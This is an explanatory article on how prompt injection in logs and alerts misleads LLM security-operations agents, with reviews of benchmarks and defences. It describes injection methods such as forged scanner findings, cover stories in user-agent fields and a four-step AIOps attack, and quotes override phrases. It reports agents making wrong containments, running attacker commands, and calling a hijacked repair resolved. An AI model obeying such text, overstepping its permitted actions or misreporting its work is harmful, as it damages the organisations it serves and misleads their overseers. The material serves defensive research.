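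The procedure rarely calls the language model while the detectors agree. It did so on 0.4% of clean traffic in the tuning data and 0.7% in the test data. The share rose to 54% with one corrupted detector and to 100% with two or more. Each call took 3.4 seconds on a laptop, compared with 2.3 seconds for a model without verification. An attacker who can corrupt one detector can therefore also increase the processing time, so the SOC needs a plan for when the model can't keep up.

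The test doesn't cover attackers who disguise the traffic itself. Most of the detectors and the comparison use the same features of the flow, so a good disguise could fool all of them together. For the branch server, a better check might be the office router's count of the data sent to 203.0.113.24, which an attacker who controls only the server can't edit. The study also used small models and attackers who never adjusted their approach, so the percentages may not apply to current systems.

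### Recognising a better source without using it

Larger and newer models handle conflicting sources better, though unevenly. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models 500 invented scenarios in which sources disagreed. In one test, the source for one answer had been right in seven of eight earlier reports, and the source for the other in four of eight. The researchers then swapped these track records and changed nothing else. A model that relied on the track records should have changed its answer.

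Most of the larger models could almost always identify the source with the better history, but many didn't use that history when choosing which source to believe. Qwen3.8-27B identified the better source 99.5% of the time, yet swapping the histories had no effect on its choices. GPT-6 Sol always identified it and always changed its answer when the histories were swapped. The swap made Claude Opus 4.7 change its answer more often by 33 percentage points and GPT-5.4 by only six, although both responded strongly to whether reports rested on independent evidence. Asking a model which sensor is more trustworthy is therefore a poor test of whether it will trust that sensor.

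Instructions helped two models with 27 billion parameters. Restating the facts about each source raised the effect of the swap from 1 to 26 points in one and from 5 to 14 in the other, and adding a rule on how to weigh evidence raised it to about 65 in both. A model with nine billion parameters hardly responded to either change. All three models were right every time when a trusted record settled the question. This fits the misreadings in the detector study, where models did better once the prompt plainly stated the result of the comparison.

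Repetition can also distort a model's judgement. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found that 11 of 13 open models ranked government and newspaper sources above individuals. But when a single social media account's claim appeared twice, all 13 preferred it to the government's version. Telling the models to judge credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Zhang, Jiang and Lu found a much smaller effect in Qwen3.5-27B, whose choices changed by two points when one report appeared twice and by 59 when a second report rested on separate evidence. The models in *Whose Facts Win?* were older and had to answer without reasoning first, so it isn't clear how much of the problem remains.

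The branch-office prompt would be better with duplicates removed and a note of which reports share an origin. If the web sensor's record appears both by itself and inside a summary, the model may count it as two reports. A program can make both changes before the model reads the prompt.

The order of the reports also affects some models' decisions. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) found that most models responded more consistently to how recent a source was than to how reliable it was labelled, and often did better when the newest source came last. An attacker who can time a forged report might exploit both tendencies by sending an all-clear just before the model decides. In Zhang, Jiang and Lu's tests, the order had almost no effect on GPT-6 Sol but shifted Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 44 points.

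### Errors that spread between agents

In systems with several agents, one agent's verdict becomes part of the evidence for later agents. Suppose one agent reads the branch office's web record, accepts the cover story and notes that the request was a scheduled test. A second agent, investigating the command shell, reads this note first. The attacker's cover story now reaches the second agent as another agent's finding.

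Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, asked four small open models multiple-choice questions, showed them the answers of six simulated peers and then asked them again. The models abandoned a correct answer in 15.6% of cases when the peers were divided and in 62.9% when all six agreed on a wrong answer. When all six agreed on the correct answer, the share of wrong answers that the models corrected rose from 32.7% to only 51.5%.

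Part of this gap may exist because the questions a model first got wrong were probably harder. The peers also gave no reasons. The effect varied by model. When all peers gave the same wrong answer, Qwen2.5-7B gave up 96% of its correct answers and Gemma-2-9B gave up 18%. Qu and colleagues recommend checking peers' answers instead of counting them. The peers' stated identity also matters. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that step-by-step reasoning removed most of the influence of identity, but in the multiple-choice tests it did not reliably prevent harmful changes while keeping useful ones.

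*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the result "false consensus" and identifies two causes. Agents built on the same model may make the same mistake independently, or they may persuade each other of it. Using different models reduces the shared mistakes but does little about the persuasion if agents still read each other's verdicts before forming their own.

### Triage agents that review their own reasoning

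The evidence from security work concerns a slightly different case, in which a model reviews its own decision with its earlier reasoning still in the prompt. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* compared five ways of organising an investigation, using GPT-4.1 and 1,247 alerts from a recorded attack, 225 of them attack-related. All five approaches missed at least 40.4% of the attack-related alerts. The simplest approach, a single pass with at most three searches, did best. A majority vote over three separate investigations missed 54.2%, as one would expect if the model keeps making the same mistakes.

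Two approaches added a review, and both introduced more errors than they corrected. When the model criticised and revised its own decision, it fixed 16 verdicts and made 79 correct ones wrong, mostly by escalating harmless alerts. Of these 95 changes, 74 happened without any new record, so the model was mostly reinterpreting evidence it had already seen. When it wrote and answered checking questions, it fixed 25 verdicts and made 132 correct ones wrong, and the number of attacks caught fell from 121 to 67.

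Empty searches were another common source of error. One approach, in which each search result guides the next step, dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned records, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. But a search may return nothing because the model used the wrong name or time, or because an attacker deleted or delayed the records.

The researchers redesigned the process around a written proposal. One agent, the Strategist, decides what to search for, and an ordinary program runs the searches and saves every result in a record that nobody can overwrite. The Strategist must then write a proposal that commits to a verdict and cites evidence for it. An Adversary looks for contradictions and gaps without seeing the Strategist's private reasoning. A Judge reads the proposal, the challenge and the evidence, and either decides or asks for another round. Closing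 an alert requires positive evidence of a harmless cause or a sufficiently complete investigation. A search that returns nothing counts as a gap.

On the same alerts, this reduced the share of attacks missed from 40.4% to 3.1% (seven of 225). The share of alerts sent to analysts rose from between 8.5% and 14.0% to 18.4%. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times and was right each time.

In all 31 of those changes, the Judge closed a harmless alert that the Strategist would have escalated, so it caught no attacks that the Strategist had missed. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the Strategist alone caught as many attacks as the full team and used less than a fifth of the tokens, but it raised five false alarms instead of one. The increase in attacks caught probably came from the Strategist's instructions and the better handling of searches. Removing the Judge, so that the Adversary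 made the decision, raised false alarms from one to nine. The test was too small to show whether the Adversary helped.

The sample was also unusually easy, because two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A program written with hindsight to escalate only alerts from those two rules would have missed five attack alerts and raised no false alarms, a better result than any of the agents achieved. The redesign caught 95% of the attack alerts in a second recorded attack with more varied methods, but there were only about 20 of them. Neither recording included a forged sensor report or a cover story aimed at the model.

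Separate contexts limit the spread of errors within one case, but a long attack may require agents to remember earlier findings. In *Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026), the ANCHOR system keeps a running record of each suspected attack and adds only findings in which the model has high confidence. This filter stops early guesses from shaping everything that follows. The design assumes that nobody manipulates the model, but in Canale's tests a short workplace note sometimes made a model confident in the wrong verdict.

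## When the analyst agent can act

A wrong verdict does limited damage as long as a person carries out the response. If a model closes the branch-office alert by mistake, a human analyst can still find the record and reopen the case. An analyst agent that can run response commands may act on a wrong verdict and change the company's network within seconds.

Suppose the company lets its agent isolate computers, block addresses and reset accounts. The agent's answer to the branch-office prompt then has two new fields, `action` and `target`:

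```
{
  "verdict": "escalate",
  "confidence": 0.91,
  "action": "block_address",
  "target": "203.0.113.24",
  "reason": "SQL injection followed by a command shell"
}
```

An agent that can act may get the verdict right and still choose the wrong action or target. Besides getting an alert closed, an attacker could try to make the agent run a command that helps them, such as one exempting their address from future alerts, or provoke a response so broad that the company shuts down its own services. In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) list commands against harmless machines among an attacker's goals. They point out that such a command could stop a controller or disconnect a sensor in a factory.

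Practitioners disagree on whether automated responses are worth the risk. In interviews with Thurner and colleagues, one practitioner called them too risky. Another thought delay was more dangerous, because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day.

Both may be right about different actions. If an attack would cost the company L, and stopping it costs C whether or not the attack is real, then acting is worthwhile when the probability of an attack exceeds C/L. Suppose an intruder who stays on the web server would eventually cost €100,000, isolating the server for an afternoon would cost €5,000 in lost orders, and disconnecting the whole branch office would cost €50,000. Isolating the server is then worthwhile if the probability of an attack is above 5%, and disconnecting the office only if it is above 50%. The conflicting sensor reports described earlier left a 22%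 chance of an attack, which would justify isolating the server but not disconnecting the office. A pipeline with one confidence threshold for all actions can't make that distinction.

### Wrong responses without an attacker's help

Koutidis and colleagues connected an open model with 14 billion parameters to a working SIEM and gave it alerts from three kinds of attack. The model could propose only actions from a fixed list, and a person had to approve each one. For password guessing, it proposed blocking the attacker's address 36 times and was right every time.

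The model handled the other two attacks worse. In response to 14 alerts about a reverse shell, a program that gives an outsider a command line, it made only one proposal. It correctly proposed stopping a process, but took the target from the wrong field. In response to 14 alerts about the misuse of a valid account, it never proposed disabling the account. It proposed four times to block the address that stood out in the log, even though an intruder with a working password can return from another address.

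Koutidis and colleagues count this last error as contained because blocking an address was on the permitted list. That seems generous, since the intruder would have kept the account. A model that picks the most prominent address may also be easy to steer if an attacker can make some other address prominent.

Even a good agent will act against harmless activity if most alerts are false. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tested a response agent from Amazon Web Services on 794 cases made by replaying patterns from real incidents. With no one trying to mislead it, the agent recognised 97.1% of real incidents and dismissed 73.4% of false alarms. If one alert in 100 were real and the agent issued a command for every alert it judged real, it would act on about 27 false alarms for each real incident.

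### OpenSec: acting on more than the attack

OpenSec (January 2026) is a simulator that tests agents that can carry out containment themselves. Each episode begins with a phishing email that gets the attacker an employee's password. The attacker uses it, moves to another computer, reaches company data and tries to send the data out. A language model plays the attacker, but a program fixes the order of these stages.

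The defending agent has 15 steps. It can search logs, open an email or alert, isolate a computer, block a domain, reset a user's account or submit its report. Each piece of evidence has a trust tier (untrusted, corroborated or verified), and every scenario includes injected text meant to steer the agent's commands. A program scores only what the agent does, so the agent gets no credit for only recommending isolation in its report.

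The main measure is the evidence-gated action rate, the share of containment actions for which the agent had already fetched trusted evidence about the target. An agent gets no credit for isolating a computer without first finding a trusted record that mentions it, even if the attacker was on that computer.

The first results covered four models, with 40 episodes each. The models took containment action in 62.5% to 100% of episodes, and in 45% to 82.5% they contained at least one harmless target. Only 37.5% to 54.2% of their actions followed trusted evidence. By February 19, the developer had added four more models, which make up the lower half of this table from *frontier security agents lack restraint* (2026):

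| Model | Episodes with containment | Episodes with a wrong containment | Actions after trusted evidence | Average step of first action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 37.5% | 4.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 39.2% | 10.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75% | 57.5% | 42.9% | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 54.2% | 9.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 97.5% | 60% | 35.2% | 4.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52.5% | 45% | 26.7% | 10.6 |
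| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 97.5% | 62.6% | 7.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 72.2% | 9.8 |

When the models acted, they always identified the real threat. They made wrong containments in addition to correct ones, but no model took more than 0.79 wrong actions for each correct one. Most containments were therefore correct, but a wrong one can still take down a system the company needs, such as billing.

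When GPT-5.2 made mistakes, it tended to isolate the computer the attacker would typically move to next, or to block domains for billing and human resources. The developer suspects that the model was following a playbook from its training data, and notes that all eight models opened their investigations with the same three kinds of query. Isolating the attacker's likely next computer isn't obviously a mistake, and some human responders might do the same. The developer didn't test any humans, so it's unclear how many wrong containments a good analyst would have made.

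An agent can look up evidence and still make a bad decision. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest evidence-gated action rate, but it took containment action against something harmless in 92.5% of episodes. The rate counts actions where the agent had looked up the target, even if what it found didn't justify the action.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the two most restrained models, took no containment action in 15 of its 40 episodes, and the attacker tried to send out the data in every one. It is hard to say how much an earlier response would have helped, because the simulated attacker advances regardless of what the defender does. OpenSec's reward subtracts points for wrong containment but not for missed containment, so its scores are lenient on such inaction. The percentages in the table measure only what the agents did.

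The test settings may have made some models look worse. OpenSec limited answers to 600 tokens and used each provider's default reasoning setting, so Kimi K2.5 reasoned before acting while Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 did not. Newer models have since replaced all eight models tested, and these rates may not apply to the newer ones.

### Injections that sound like security work

Obvious commands to ignore previous instructions worked in at most 7.5% of OpenSec episodes. Text written in security terms, such as a fake advisory or a forged log entry, worked in 15% to 25% of episodes for the first four models. For two of the models added later, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, it worked in 42.5% and 45%. More elaborate attacks, which used several steps or several languages, worked in at most 15%.

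*frontier security agents lack restraint* counts an injection as successful if the agent makes a tool call containing something from the injected text, such as a domain that appears nowhere else. Taken literally, this would include a log search for that domain, which a careful investigator might run. If the count does include such searches, the rate of harmful actions is lower than the reported success rate.

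Injected text also can't explain most of the wrong containments. GPT-5.2 contained a harmless target in 82.5% of episodes but followed the domain-phrased text in only 25%. Measuring how much the text contributed would require running the same scenarios without it. An attacker may not need injected text, because if an agent reliably blocks the billing domain whenever it sees a phishing attack, sending a phishing email is enough to trigger the block.

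### LogJack: fixes that the attacker wrote

OpenSec's agents have only three containment commands. In LogJack, Shah gave models much broader powers, including a shell and the AWS command line. The models worked as debugging agents, which investigate faults instead of security alerts, but the attack route is the same as for other agents in IT operations. An outsider sends input that makes an application fail, and the error message in the log quotes that input.

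Shah wrote 32 attack texts and placed them in realistic logs and error reports. One describes a permission failure and gives a "resolution" from an invented company procedure, which would grant an account sweeping permissions. Six of the texts would lead a model that followed them to run the attacker's code. Shah tested each of eight models on every text five times, for 160 trials per model, and the test program intercepted commands before they could do any damage. Ten more logs contained realistic errors but no attack.

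In the table, "injected command" means the model's first dangerous command matched the attacker's word for word. The last two columns come from separate trials, one with an added instruction not to execute fixes and one with the harmless logs.

| Model | Injected command | Any dangerous command | Flagged the injection | Injected command, told not to execute | Dangerous command, harmless logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
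| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 0% | 30.0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 6.3% | 1.9% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 9.4% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 8.8% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 10.0% | 0% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 21.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 80.0% | 0.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 71.9% | 0% | 0% |

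The wording mattered as much as it did in the studies of log labels. GPT-4o resisted a text containing the words "SYSTEM OVERRIDE" in all five trials but ran the command from the invented company procedure in all five. Devstral's stated reason for running that command was that the logs documented the resolution. Results for the same text tend to repeat, so 160 trials of 32 texts provide less information than 160 different texts would, and the true margins of error are wider than the published ones.

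Telling the agent to report its findings without executing any fixes almost eliminated the problem for seven of the models, but Llama still ran the attacker's command in 30% of trials. Because the agent keeps its tools and may disobey the instruction, Shah recommends withholding any tools it doesn't need. Neither measure helps a SOC that wants its agent to contain attacks by itself.

Some models recognised many injections but also ran dangerous commands. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged the injection in 115 trials and ran a dangerous command in 31, though never the attacker's exact command. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged it in 128 and ran a dangerous command in 25. These totals don't show how often both happened in the same trial, and in theory the two sets of trials might not overlap for either model.

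Opus ran dangerous commands on 18% of the harmless logs, so many of those it ran during the attacks may have been unrelated to the injected text. Sonnet ran none on the harmless logs, which suggests that the injected text did influence it. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised a text as suspicious and removed the address to which the command would have sent data, but ran the rest of the command, which would have changed a setting on a production system.

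Llama's 44% on harmless logs suggests a risk for agents that read old cases. Some of these logs described resolved incidents and the steps taken. A SOC agent that behaved the same way might read last month's notes on the branch server and isolate the server again.

### Filters that missed the text in its log

Shah also used filters designed to detect prompt injection to check everything the agents read. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield caught one of the 32 attack texts, the one with "SYSTEM OVERRIDE". Google's Model Armor caught none. ProtectAI's open-source classifier caught one and also flagged a harmless log. Amazon's Bedrock filter doesn't inspect the results of tool calls, so it couldn't have caught any.

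All the filters detected the same texts when they appeared without the log formatting. Shah attributes this to the filters being trained on blunt commands, and to timestamps, service names and error codes making the same text look like routine operations. If a vendor demonstrates a filter by pasting in an injection by itself, the result is therefore poor evidence of how the filter will perform in a SIEM.

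Filtering the contents of `user_agent` before the template adds the rest of the log might help. But attackers could then more easily get instructions past the filter by splitting them across several entries, as Karanjai and colleagues did. When Shah reported the Model Armor results to Google, the company replied that its reward programme doesn't cover ways around its safety filters.

### Actuator hijacking and induced over-response

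Nguyen uses the term "actuator hijacking" for attacks in which text in a log makes an autonomous SOC carry out a harmful privileged action. The attacker has no access to the SOC and can only cause activity on a computer that it monitors, which any attack does anyway. Nguyen divides the possible results into five categories:

- suppressing a detection
- turning the defences against the organisation itself
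- making one command affect many machines
- corrupting the incident record
- "context bleed", presumably when text from one case influences another

Nguyen tested this on a deployed detection and response system in which a model read the logs and its decisions became firewall rules. Attacks hijacked the system in three of eight scenarios, and in one of those the system blocked the network's own gateway. None of the eight succeeded after Nguyen required every part of a command to come from a trusted field. The tests prove that the attack can work, but eight scenarios with one model on one installation are weak evidence of how often it would work elsewhere, or how well the defence would hold up.

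Attackers could trick automated defenses into over-responding before language models existed. *Log injection* describes flaws in BlockHosts and DenyHosts, programs that read failed logins from a log and block the addresses responsible. By forging log text, a remote attacker could make them block any address. DenyHosts also accepted the word "all" in place of an address, which blocked the entire internet and overrode the list of exempt addresses. Developers could fix these flaws by correcting the fixed patterns the programs followed, but a language model has no equivalent line of code to correct.

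In *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC*, Addington (2026) tested an agent based on GPT-4 on 50 synthetic incidents. Ten contained injected text, and five contained forged logs that blamed the company's own machines. Across these 15, the agent took a destructive or incorrect action 22% of the time. Addington warns that isolating a domain controller, the server that checks employees' logins, could lock out the whole company.

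The agent also made such errors in 14% of cases with unusual but harmless activity, so the attacker may have contributed little. A policy gate reduced both rates to zero. But when Addington removed the gate's check on where evidence came from, eight of the ten injections succeeded. This is hard to reconcile with the agent's overall error rate without any gate, which implies fewer successes.

### GhostJacking as a completed repair

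GhostJacking is the closest parallel in real products to an attack through the branch-office web server. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* reports that the injected user-agent string imitated output from a security scanner. The AI agent changed the company's domain records to resolve the supposed finding, which could send web and email traffic to the attacker. Tenet, which demonstrated the attack, found at least 48 organisations whose setup might be vulnerable.

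In this case, a person asked the agent to review a blocked request. According to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, the agent then reported the issue as resolved. Anyone reading only that report would have thought the repair had succeeded. Other security software might not flag the problem either. Tenet's researchers point out that endpoint defences treat an agent's actions as authorised.

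In a laboratory test, Tenet also used one AI agent to devise an attack on another. Each refusal by the target revealed something about the wording it would accept, and the attacking agent revised the text until it worked. An outside attacker wouldn't normally see those refusals, but could test the attack on the same commercial model before sending anything to the company. Revising the attack this way may help explain why Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so much worse against GhostJacking than in LogJack.

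### The branch office ignored or cut off

The branch-office attacker might want the agent to do nothing. If the agent accepts the cover story about a scheduled test, it won't run a containment command, and the command shell on the server will stay available. If the agent can create exemptions, it might also exempt 203.0.113.24 until the supposed test is over. The attacker's later requests would then raise no alerts.

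To cut off the office, the attacker could write a sentence that looks like a scanner's finding and names the office's gateway as the source of the attack. The three sensors have already correctly reported an attack, so the agent has good reason to act, and the injected text only has to change the target. An attacker who wanted the agent to do nothing would have to overcome that evidence. Making an agent quicker to respond could therefore reduce missed attacks but make it easier to redirect its response.

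If the agent blocks the gateway, customers can't look up their orders and employees lose their connection to head office. The sensors can no longer send records to the SIEM, so the SOC can't see what the intruder does next on the office's network. The command to undo the block may need the same connection, in which case someone has to drive to the branch office.

An intruder would also lose remote access to the server, so this outcome suits a saboteur or an extortionist better than a spy who still needs that access. It might also suit someone who only wanted the order database, because the 4.8 megabytes left the server in the response to the first request, and no containment command after the alert could have recovered them.

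## Filtering, marking and training against injected text

A sentence that makes the agent block the branch office's gateway would arrive in one text field. Before the agent reads that field, the company can shorten the text, search it for known phrases, replace it with a placeholder, mark it as untrusted or have a model inspect it. The company can also choose an analyst model whose developer trained it to ignore instructions in data. A filter that deletes a suspicious sentence does little harm in a chatbot or office assistant, but in a SOC the deleted sentence may be evidence.

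### Length limits, escaping and known phrases

The first measures take effect when the SIEM parses the record. A length limit truncates each field to its first few hundred characters. This stops very long injections, but an injected instruction may need only a dozen words. Truncation may also remove evidence of the attack, as with the padded order lookup described earlier. Escaping preserves the evidence because a program can reverse it, but the injected instruction remains intelligible to a language model.

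A pattern filter searches for phrases from earlier attacks and removes them. Gazani and colleagues built one into Wazuh, an open-source SIEM, as the first layer of a two-layer design from September 2026. When Wazuh splits a log entry into fields, the filter looks for these phrases and copies the suspicious text into a separate field. A rule then raises an alert, and a script cuts the text to a maximum length and replaces the phrases with fixed markers. In a demonstration, the filter caught "ignore previous instructions" surrounded by a lot of random padding in the username of a failed SSH login.

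The filter did much worse on a set of 20 test texts, stopping only three. Eight of the 20 were direct overrides, which have the most recognisable wording, so the filter must have missed at least five of those. A longer list of phrases would help until attackers reworded their texts.

The alert is probably more useful than the removal. A customer looking up an order has no reason to tell a language model to ignore its instructions, so such an instruction in the branch-office user agent is strong evidence of an attack. But an analyst who sees only a marker in place of the text can't tell whether the attacker wanted the case closed or the gateway blocked, and knowing that would be a clue to the rest of the plan. The SIEM should therefore keep the original entry and clean only the copy sent to the model.

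### A false diagnosis in the error log

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, showed that an attacker can do without the phrases these filters look for. Their targets were agents for IT operations, which investigate software faults and propose or carry out repairs. The attack has four steps:

1. A program explores the public website and lists the addresses that accept input.
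2. It sends requests for pages, products or users that don't exist, with the attacker's text in every field it can change. Applications tend to log errors in detail, so some of the text ends up in the logs.
3. The burst of errors sets off an alert, which starts the agent.
4. The agent reads the logs and finds a ready-made explanation for the errors.

The injected text contains a plausible cause and a matching repair. In the published example, the stated cause is the web server's outdated encryption support, and the recommended repair is to add a new software source, which the attacker controls, and upgrade from it. The text is closer to a cover story than to a command, although it includes a recommendation. On a test copy of a social network, 120 requests produced 29 log entries or other records containing the text.

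The researchers tested each combination of three applications, two agent designs, two models and three harmful repairs five times. In these 180 trials, the agent proposed the attacker's repair about 90% of the time (96% with GPT-4o and 84% with GPT-4.1). The attacker needed no login and no knowledge of the agent. Ten ordinary injections, such as requests to ignore all previous instructions, never worked, even against the most vulnerable configuration. The agent flagged more than half of them as malicious.

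Some agents made the false diagnosis more convincing by looking up the web server's exact version and adding it to their reports. A person reviewing the repair would then have found accurate internal details that the attacker never supplied.

### Replacing the text with placeholders

Pasquini and colleagues then turned the attack tool into a defence called AIOpsShield. Before deployment, the defender runs the tool against their own application, with a harmless marker word in place of the attack, and searches all the logs and measurements for that word to find where an outsider can write. A language model then writes a template for each kind of entry, and a program checks that the template picks out the marker. The three test applications needed 84, 12 and 132 templates.

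When the agent later requests logs, AIOpsShield replaces each untrusted value with a numbered label, such as USERAGENT-42. The same value always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one browser string appeared in 40 requests. The stored logs don't change, so people can still read the original text. None of the attacks succeeded with AIOpsShield in place.

However, these were the same attacks as before, and none had been redesigned to get around the cleaning. An attacker who knew about AIOpsShield would look for an entry that matches no template, because such entries reach the agent unchanged. In the published example, the template accepts any username without a line break, so a username containing one might get through if the application logs it as typed. The defender has an advantage in this search because they can read the application's source code, which the attacker usually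 can't see.

The cleaning had little effect on how often the agents succeeded. In 12 tasks with three runs each, an agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without it and 17 with it. The agent never solved five of the tasks with or without the cleaning, so the cleaning couldn't have lowered its success rate on those. The faults included a wrong network port and an unregistered database user, and text typed by visitors wouldn't have helped to diagnose them.

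### When the attacker's text is the evidence

On the branch server, what the visitor typed is the attack. After the same cleaning, the web record in the prompt would read:

```
web record: path="PATH-3", query="QUERY-17",
  user_agent="USERAGENT-42", source_ip=203.0.113.24,
  status=200, bytes_sent=4812077
```

The condition "1 equals 1" has disappeared along with any injected instruction. In the original alert this might not matter, because the network detector, the endpoint sensor and the size of the response still indicate an attack. But if the attacker disguised the request so that the network detector missed it, the query was the clearest sign of SQL injection. Without that condition, the model would see a lookup with an unusually large response. The cover story about a scheduled test would also disappear, which helps, but so would a real tester's note.

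Pasquini and colleagues expect their attack to carry over to AI-driven SOCs, but didn't test the cleaning there. As a compromise, a program could replace the text with facts about it, such as the length of the query, whether it contains a database condition and whether the user agent matches a known browser. The model could then use the content without reading the attacker's words. But the program would report only the signs someone had thought to look for, and catching the others is much of the reason for using a language model.

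Placeholders therefore seem better suited to some fields than others. The text of a user agent rarely determines the outcome of a case, so hiding it removes little useful evidence, but the text of a PowerShell command or the body of a phishing email often does, and hiding it leaves the model with little evidence to judge.

### Marking untrusted fields

Wrapping untrusted fields in tags, as Pandey and Bhujang did, destroys no evidence and adds only a few tokens, so there is little reason not to do it. In their tests, it protected labels from forged notes but not from forged tags. Using a new random tag for each prompt would make the tags harder to forge. But as Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ActGuard*, the injected instruction stays in the prompt, where it can still influence what the model does next.

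Developers can also easily leave a field unmarked. The prompt that Gazani and colleagues published puts the full log entry between tags named "untrusted_log", but prints usernames and program names separately outside them. Their own demonstration used an attempted username to deliver an injection. The prompt also includes a rule near the end that all alert data is untrusted, which may make up for the missing tags.

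Strong models sometimes break such rules. The security company Reco planted a fake internal note in a customer record and had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, read it. The operator's prompt told the model to treat record fields as passive data, never to follow instructions in them and to flag any it found. The model followed the note anyway and looked up an unrelated company's sales deals. One published example is not enough to estimate how often the model would do this.

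### Models that look for injections

A detector model judges whether a piece of text contains an injection. If the detector flags the text, the pipeline blocks the whole message or removes the suspicious part. In LogJack, commercial detectors missed nearly every attack text once it was placed in a realistic log. In tests by Pasquini and colleagues, Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 missed every attack text, and DataSentinel, a research system, missed 85%. None of the three raised a false alarm. RSA Conference, whose laboratory led that research, says the texts were too unlike the detectors' training examples, and Shah explained the LogJack results in much the same way.

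Gazani and colleagues use a language model as their second layer, through NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for putting checks around a model. Before an alert reaches the analyst model, the toolkit sends it to the language model with a list of attack patterns, and the language model decides whether to block it. This check stopped 18 of the 20 test texts, but missed a demand for an unauthorised action and an override that took control of the model.

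Twenty texts are too few for a reliable rate, since 18 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of about 68% to 99%. The researchers also don't report how often harmless alerts caused false alarms, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 20. The two layers' counts add up to 21, so at least one text would have set off both.

The test used the same model, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, to check and analyse the alerts. The checker reads the same hostile text as the analyst, so wording that fools one may fool the other. Shah and Kathrotia (2026) warn in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that attackers can target any model-based check in this way. They prefer checks by ordinary programs where possible. Where a model is necessary, they suggest that it only extract facts and that fixed rules make the decision.

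When the service in the Wazuh design blocks an alert, it returns a prewritten answer and records the attempt, and the SIEM raises a high-severity alert that shows the source address. But the analyst model never assesses the original alert. If the prewritten answer recommended no action, an attacker could try to prevent containment by including an injection obvious enough to be blocked. A blocked alert should therefore always go to a person.

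*ActGuard* loses less evidence because it removes text only after the text seems to have affected an action. At each step, the agent predicts which tools it will need next. If it then chooses an unexpected tool, a program finds the passages most related to that choice and removes them one at a time, measuring how much each removal lowers the probability of the unexpected tool relative to an expected one. If the tool is expected, the program looks for the source of the tool's target, such as an address or a command. A verifier model reads the suspicious passages, the system masks those the verifier confirms as malicious, and the agent chooses again.

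In the branch-office case, *ActGuard* could trace the order to block the gateway back to the attacker's user agent and hide only that field. Wang, Gu and colleagues report that attacks succeeded about as often as against the best existing defences, and that agents completed nearly as many tasks under attack as without one. They tested shopping, banking and office tasks, not security work. Because *ActGuard* inspects tool calls, it would miss an injection that only led an analyst model to write "close".

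### Training the model to ignore instructions in data

Developers can train the analyst model itself to resist injected text, which leaves all the evidence in the prompt. Two general methods have influenced much of the later work. StruQ (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2025) puts the operator's instruction and the data in separate parts of the prompt, divided by reserved markers. A program deletes any copies of these markers from the data so that an attacker can't forge them. Training examples then teach the model to ignore instructions in the data part. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to follow the higher-ranked source when instructions conflict. The operator ranks above the user, and the user ranks above text returned by tools.

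*SecureCAI* (Ali, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) adapted this kind of training to security work. The researchers started with five written principles, such as never carrying out a command found in the material under analysis and never playing down a threat because the material says so. A model criticised and revised its own answers according to these principles, and the researchers trained it on the revisions.

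In the next stage, the model learned from pairs of answers to the same input. If an injected instruction asks the model to close the branch-office case, the good answer reports the SQL injection and the bad one closes the case. Let *a* be the logarithm of how many times more likely the good answer has become since this stage began, and *b* the same for the bad answer. The main part of the training minimises

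−log σ(β(*a* − *b*)),

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the difference counts. The value falls as the good answer gains on the bad one.

A third stage makes known unsafe answers less likely. The term for this stage has the wrong sign in the published formula, which would make them more likely. This is presumably a misprint, because the paper's text describes the opposite effect.

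The table gives average attack success over six kinds of attack, including poisoned logs, emails and malware, and average performance on harmless security tasks.

| Method | Successful attacks | Performance on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Model without safety training | 80.4% | 91.5% |
| Filter for statistically unusual text | 45.8% | 75.0% |
| General training on written principles | 40.4% | 89.7% |
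| Instruction hierarchy | 36.0% | 86.7% |
| SecureCAI | 4.3% | 95.1% |

The 4.3% figure is hard to trust. Ali and colleagues report 51,750 training pairs and 51,750 test samples, and don't describe any separation between the two. The 12,450 poisoned logs contained only four variants of injected text, so the model may have learned to recognise those four. The paper doesn't name the base model, which makes the result harder to reproduce.

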